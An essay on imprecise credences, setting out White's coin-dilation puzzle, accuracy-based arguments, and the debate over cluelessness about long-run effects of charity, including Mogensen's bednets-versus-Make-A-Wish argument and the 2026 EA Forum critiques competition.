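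Suppose that in the coin game the coin has landed but a cloth covers the label. You can bet on heads now or after lifting the cloth, risking $1 to win $2. If you bet now, the bet is worth $0.50 on every function, so the Conservative rule allows it. If you look first, the rule will make you refuse the bet whichever label you see. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.50 to keep the label covered. Stewart and Nielsen note that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition".

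In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) showed that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision theories. As a partial repair, they prefer theories that *permit* you to avoid free evidence over theories that *require* you to. The Liberal rule does better by this standard because it still allows you to take the favourable bet after looking. But it also allows you to refuse the bet, and if you expect to refuse, it makes sense to pay not to look.

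How much this counts against imprecise credences depends on what you can commit yourself to. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, points out that sequential decisions raise the question of which actions count as available. If you can commit yourself to taking the bet whatever the label turns out to be, you lose nothing by looking, because this policy is worth $0.50 on every function. You have a reason to avoid the evidence only if you can't trust yourself to carry out the policy.

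### A million coins

White also describes a million coins, each labelled in the same way with a different proposition for which your range is [0.4, 0.6]. White tosses them all and you read the labels. For each coin, your credence in heads widens to [0.4, 0.6], and White concludes that your expectation for the proportion of heads must widen to the same range. Yet you should surely remain almost certain that about half of the coins landed heads.

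White's conclusion doesn't follow from the separate ranges alone. Take a function that gives every proposition a probability of 0.6 and treats them all as independent. About half of the labels will show a proposition and about half will show a negation. Heads has a probability of 0.6 for the coins that show a proposition and 0.4 for the others, so the expected number of heads is

500,000 × 0.6 + 500,000 × 0.4 = 500,000.

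The standard deviation is only about 490, so this function still makes it almost certain that between 49.8% and 50.2% of the coins landed heads.

To expect 60% heads, you need a function that gives 0.6 to each proposition that came up and 0.4 to each proposition whose negation came up. If your representor contains every combination of values between 0.4 and 0.6, it contains such a function whichever labels show. Updating won't remove it, because every function gave this sequence of labels the same tiny probability. With this representor, your credence that between 49% and 51% of the coins landed heads widens from almost exactly 1 to a range from almost 0 to almost 1.

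A representor shouldn't contain all these combinations if you know that the propositions have a common source. Suppose you draw marbles from one urn, putting each back before the next draw, and each proposition says that a different draw produced a black marble. You know that between 40% and 60% of the marbles are black. Your evidence is the same for every draw, so your representor shouldn't include a function that favours black on some draws and white on others, and you can stay almost certain that about half of the coins landed heads.

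But suppose the propositions concern a million unrelated subjects, and your evidence about each leaves open every value from 0.4 to 0.6, whatever the values of the others. Then a representor that includes everything the evidence leaves open must include every combination of those values. You can't avoid this by requiring each function to give all the propositions the same value, because the result would depend on which member of each pair you called "p" and which "not-p".

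This case is harder for defenders of imprecise credences than the game with one coin. For any one function you pick before the tosses, the labels are overwhelmingly unlikely to favour heads nearly often enough to make 60% heads the expected result. Afterwards, the representor is sure to contain a function for which this has happened, but only because it contained one for every possible sequence of labels. It seems unreasonable to give up a near certainty on that basis.

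### Does accuracy permit widening?

Some philosophers try to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of having accurate beliefs. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, ask whether this aim rules out moving from a precise credence to a range that includes it. They use "dilating" for widening *without* new evidence, so their results don't apply directly to the coin game, where you learn which label is showing.

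The standard approach uses scoring rules, which measure how far a credence is from the truth. If a rule gives each state of belief a single number and meets some plausible conditions, for every precise state there is an imprecise one that is equally accurate however the world turns out. Accuracy then gives you no reason not to widen. Scoring each function in the representor separately has stranger results. For example, Delia has a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, but thinks it would be fun to believe in it. She widens her credence to [0,1] and then narrows it to 0.9. She has learned nothing, yet neither step makes her less accurate by this standard. This approach also could not explain why your credence in heads for a fair coin should be 1/2 and not [0,1].

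Builes and colleagues prefer to judge credences by the guesses they allow, using a framework of Horowitz's. When you have to choose between two answers, you may give either unless you are more confident in the other. If you are 40% confident of rain and must guess either "rain" or "this fair coin will land heads", you have to guess heads. If you widened your credence in rain to [0.3, 0.7], you could guess either. Judged by your original credence, widening only adds guesses that are less likely to be true, so you shouldn't widen it. Narrowing a range adds no guesses, so accuracy gives you no reason to avoid it.

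New evidence changes the first of these verdicts. Suppose that after seeing the label you must guess either that the coin landed heads or that an unrelated event with a chance of 0.4 occurred. With a credence of [0,1] in heads, you may guess either. If you always guess the unrelated event, you will be right 40% of the time, compared with 50% if you always guess heads. But on a function with x = 0.1, the best plan is to guess the event after "p" and heads after "not-p", which is right (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 65% of the time. So unlike widening without evidence, seeing the label allows better guesses as well as worse ones, though you don't know which plan is better.

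Allowing you to narrow your credences is also awkward in the coin game. After "p" shows, you could narrow your credences in heads and p to 1/2 and so recover your old opinion about the coin. But as far as accuracy is concerned, you could just as well narrow them both to 0.9, although you have learned nothing about whether p is true.

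## Does the puzzle undermine the claim that we are clueless about the long run?

Some philosophers use imprecise credences to argue that the long-run effects of our actions are so hard to predict that we can't tell which actions would do the most good. If White's puzzle shows that rational credences are always precise, then one of the premises of this argument is false, but it doesn't follow that we would know what to do.

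### Simple and complex cluelessness

If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay is very likely to change which child they have. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of your stopping. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that effects like these leave us clueless about which actions have the best consequences.

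*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) accepts that you can never be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn out better than another. The unforeseeable effects probably won't cancel out. If each one adds or removes a unit of value at random, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. But Greaves denies that these effects make any difference to the comparison of *expected* values. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and the two stories are equally plausible. If you give them equal credence, they cancel exactly in expectation, and the foreseeable benefit determines which action has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless.

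Greaves's argument needs some form of the Principle of Indifference, which Lenman rejects. She replies that the familiar paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle, and cites White in support. She borrows his term "evidential symmetry", calls his defence of Indifference persuasive, and agrees with him that rejecting all such reasoning goes too far. She doesn't mention the coin puzzle, White's argument against imprecise credences, although she uses such credences later in the same paper.

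*Complex cluelessness* arises when you have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because of the child deaths it prevents. But preventing those deaths also affects population size, and foreign funding of health services might weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few don't mirror each other. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in p and not-p whenever the arguments about p are inconclusive.

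You could still settle on some precise credence and maximize expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the right response, but it doesn't explain why such choices seem so much more troubling than ordinary gambles. So she explores a model in which your representor contains every probability function that the evidence supports equally well. You are clueless when the action with the highest expected value differs between those functions. She is tentative about the model, partly because choices about jobs, children and even caffeine have the same structure, yet most people make them without much distress.

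### Bednets or a day as Batman's sidekick

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, draws a more definite conclusion from the model. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, such as a boy who spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. The evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that AMF could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. AMF looks like the obvious choice for someone who only wants to do as much good as possible, but Mogensen argues as follows:

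1. Long-run effects account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations.
2. The evidence about those effects is too incomplete and ambiguous to support precise credences.
3. A rational donor's representor should therefore be wide enough to include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
4. Under the *maximality rule*, an option is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor.
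5. So the donor may give to Make-A-Wish.

The first step relies on the enormous number of people who may live in the future. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Even a tiny effect of bednets on that risk could outweigh the lives they save now. For the second step, Mogensen cites studies with conflicting results on how far parents respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. Even if the results agreed, a larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and either could affect the risk of extinction.

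Mogensen admits that the third step rests on intuition, since there is no accepted account of how wide a range should be. White's Chance Grounding Thesis would provide one, but Mogensen rejects it, citing a counterexample from Joyce. An urn contains coins with a black side and a grey side, and for every coin biased towards black, another is equally biased towards grey. You toss a coin drawn at random. Its chance of landing grey could be anything, yet your credence in grey should be exactly 1/2. This is Mogensen's only discussion of White, and it does not address dilation.

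Maximality doesn't treat the two donations as equally good. If they were, an extra dollar for one of them would settle the choice, but the functions would still rank the donations differently. The verdict can also change when there are more options. If a third charity beat Make-A-Wish on every function, maximality would forbid giving to Make-A-Wish, even though it permitted the gift when AMF was the only alternative. Mogensen expects GiveWell's other top-rated charities to fare no better than AMF in a direct comparison, and doubts that projects aimed at the far future would either, because there is so little evidence that they work.

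Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to dismiss. Greaves considers the same rule under a different name and finds it too shallow, because under it a clueless person should simply pick, as if choosing between equally good options. She prefers a rule on which it can be *indeterminate* whether an option is permissible.

### Would precise credences help?

White's puzzle suggests a quick way to reject Mogensen's conclusion:

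1. If imprecise credences are rational, it is rational for your credence in heads to widen in the coin game whichever label shows.
2. That is never rational.
3. So rational credences are precise.
4. If your credences are precise, each of your options has a single expected value.
5. So expected value ranks your options, and you aren't clueless about which to choose.

White argues for the first three steps, and Greaves attributes the last two to a sceptic about cluelessness. It is harder to find someone who makes the whole argument. The philosopher Richard Chappell comes closest, having been satisfied by 2008 that White had proved that perfectly rational agents couldn't have imprecise credences. But Chappell's later work on cluelessness argues differently. Chappell (2023), in *The cluelessness objection*, asks whether near-term expected value can still guide us when the unknown long-term stakes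 are far larger. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, defends precise credences without mentioning White or dilation. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, also prefers precise estimates, but because decision rules for imprecise credences seem to lead to excessive scepticism.

There is good reason to doubt the second step, because it relies on a simple version of Reflection that is hard to defend. But if that step is true, it doesn't apply only to credences expressed as ranges of numbers. Eva and Stern showed that people who only make comparisons such as "more likely than" can lose their opinion about heads in the same way. So you can't protect cluelessness from White's argument just by dropping the numbers and saying that the long-run effects are impossible to compare.

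The larger problem comes after the third step. In the coin game, White can say which precise credence you should have, because you have no evidence about p and Indifference gives you 1/2. In complex cluelessness you have plenty of evidence, of different kinds and pointing in different directions, so Indifference doesn't apply. According to Greaves, White also defends Indifference by suggesting that its paradoxes come from counting too many propositions as evidentially symmetric. If so, avoiding the paradoxes means the principle gives a precise credence in fewer cases.

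Take an invented project that gains 100 units of value if some proposition G is true and loses 80 if G is false. Its expected value is

100 × P(G) − 80 × (1 − P(G)) = 180 × P(G) − 80,

which is positive when P(G) is above 4/9. Suppose two people study the same inconclusive evidence, and one settles on a credence of 0.4 while the other settles on 0.5. The project is worth −8 to the first and +10 to the second. Each of them has a ranking, but nothing in White's argument tells them whose ranking to trust.

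Mogensen's argument for cluelessness also doesn't depend on dilation, because it requires only that your range of credences is wide when you choose. Someone who found dilation intolerable could adopt a different updating rule, despite the drawbacks described earlier, and still be unable to rank the two charities.

### Uncertainty about which credence is right

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, defends precise credences without relying on dilation. She starts from the complaint that any exact number would be arbitrary when the evidence is murky. Ranges face the same complaint, since it is hard to say why your credence should be [0.2, 0.8] rather than [0.2, 0.80001]. A defender of ranges could answer that the boundaries are vague, and that some probability functions in the set should count for more than others. But Carr thinks these weights would just be your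 credences about which probability function the evidence supports. You could then have a precise credence and be unsure whether it is the rational one.

In the project case, your credence in G might be 0.5 while you suspect the evidence supports 0.4. In the coin game, your credence in heads would never widen, though you could be very unsure that you had the right number.

Carr's view doesn't specify that number. She says that specifying it would undermine her view, because on her view you should withhold judgement about which credences are rational. On the simplest version, you act on the credence you actually have. So if your credence in G was 0.5, you would carry out the project while doubting whether you ought to have that credence.

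Carr also considers the possibility that the evidence doesn't determine which credence is rational. Suppose you promise someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and they arrive in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether you owe them the money, but it doesn't follow that you should pay them in some indeterminate way. Likewise, you might be required to have a precise credence even though it is indeterminate which one. This is a good reply to the view that indeterminate evidence must produce indeterminate beliefs. But if it is indeterminate whether your credence in G should be 0.4 or 0.5, it is also indeterminate whether the credence you should have makes the project worth doing. That is very close to the account of cluelessness that Greaves finds most promising, so you could accept that all rational credences are precise and still face nearly the same problem.

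### The debate in 2026

For its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17 to 23 August 2026), the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources), held a competition for critiques of an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni. According to the forum's *CFP*, DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare them, whether we use precise expected values or informal best guesses. Someone who wants to benefit everyone impartially would therefore have no justified view about which of two actions does more good.

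Chappell's 2026 essay, which came out of that discussion, separates how to arrive at a credence from which credence the evidence supports. The second question might have an exact answer even if we have no reliable method for finding it. Chappell is also more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad in expectation than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. The essay proposes as a default that actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run.

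A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who weighs the same considerations as Chappell but judges that nuclear war would be good in expectation, and asked why we should trust one over the other. Chappell answered that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can settle a dispute with someone who expects the future to be unlike the past. That seems right as a reply to a demand for proof, but it helps less with an example Chappell mentions, in which clearing forests for factory farms might reduce suffering by reducing the number of insects. Chappell says the expected value in that case is a judgement call, and DiGiovanni's side doubts that such a call can justify a preference.

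Defenders of imprecision have several replies to the demand for a best guess. Having to choose doesn't show that you have a precise credence, because when the total consequences don't settle the matter, you can choose for other reasons, such as a duty to the people in front of you. Averaging over the representor doesn't help much, since the right weights may be just as unclear. Taking midpoints can also give inconsistent answers. If a probability is the product of two factors that each range from 0.2 to 0.8, it ranges from 0.04 to 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34, but multiplying the factors' midpoints gives 0.25. Forecasters do better than chance when they give precise probabilities for difficult geopolitical questions, which is some evidence that their guesses contain information, but no one has been able to check such guesses about the far future. These replies are reasonable defences of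 ranges, though none deals with dilation.

The competition didn't settle the dispute. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, counted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for a challenge based on third actions and mixed actions, and essays on degrees of justification and on a "person-centered" response to cluelessness tied for second. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. According to *Results*, they saw some promise in the winning approaches but didn't significantly change their minds. Their reaction is weak evidence about who is right, since two of the three were defending arguments of their own.

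One exchange under Chappell's essay bears on White's puzzle. Chappell argued that you can have a reason to prefer one option now even if you couldn't rank the two once you knew more, and used an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two bags each contain a ticket for a different holiday, and you don't know which ticket is in which bag. You can't rank the holidays, and an extra $20 wouldn't change that. But if one bag also contains $20, you should surely take that bag, even though you know you would lose this preference if you looked inside.

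The commenter objected that this violates Reflection. Defenders of imprecise credences can't easily make that objection, because to answer White they have to say that you can keep a credence of 1/2 in heads while knowing that you will soon have no definite opinion. If that is reasonable, a future inability to rank the holidays doesn't show that you should be unable to rank the bags now. But Hare's example doesn't restore the case for bednets, because it relies on your having no more reason to expect either ticket in one bag than in the other, and complex cluelessness lacks that symmetry.

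### What a study can do to a good project

Suppose that in the invented project G now has a probability of exactly 1/2 on every function in your representor. The project is then worth +10 on all of them, so maximality requires you to carry it out if the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Let L be a proposition about the long run that is independent of G on every function and whose probability ranges over [0.2, 0.8]. A study will report whether G and L *match*, meaning both are true or both are false.

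The arithmetic is the same as in the coin game, with G in place of heads. If a function assigns probability x to L, it assigns probability x to G after the report "match" and 1 − x after "differ".

| Probability of L | Project's value before the study | After "match" | After "differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +10 | −44 | +64 |
| 0.5 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.8 | +10 | +64 | −44 |

Whichever report you get, the project's value now ranges from −44 to +64, so maximality no longer requires you to carry it out. You could have predicted this before the study began.

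Research on bednets could have the same effect. Let L be the claim that a larger population would be better in the long run, and let G be the claim that bednets change the population in the better direction. If you think bednets are exactly as likely to raise the population as to lower it, your credence in G is 1/2. You then learn from a study that they raise it. Given this finding, G is true if and only if L is, so your credence in G widens to match your credence in L. Learning how bednets affect the population has made you less able to say whether that effect is good.

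You would do better with precise credences. If your credence in L is 0.6, the project is worth +28 after "match" and −8 after "differ". You would carry it out only after "match", which gives you an average of 14 instead of 10. This favours precision if 0.6 is a reasonable credence. If 0.6 is arbitrary, so is the apparent gain, because the same plan is worth −22 under a function that gives L a probability of 0.2.

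People with imprecise credences need not avoid research. Suppose a second study will tell you whether L is true. Your credence in G widens after the first study, but the two studies together tell you whether G is true, so you can carry out the project only when it will succeed. This plan is worth 50 on every function, since G has probability 1/2 and you gain 100 when it is true. If the two studies together cost less than 40, maximality favours paying for them over going ahead without research.

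Research that only partly narrows the range for L may not settle whether to carry out the project. If the range narrows to [0.6, 0.8], the project is worth between +28 and +64 after "match" and between −44 and −8 after "differ", so maximality gives a definite answer in both cases. But if the range narrows only to [0.4, 0.7], the value after "match" runs from −8 to +46, and maximality permits either carrying out the project or dropping it.

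For bednets, the second study may never be possible. Researchers can measure how child mortality affects birth rates over a few decades, but Mogensen points out that changes to the long-run course of civilization take too long for anyone to observe. If researchers answer only the questions they can study, someone who follows the maximality rule could end up with fewer definite recommendations than before.
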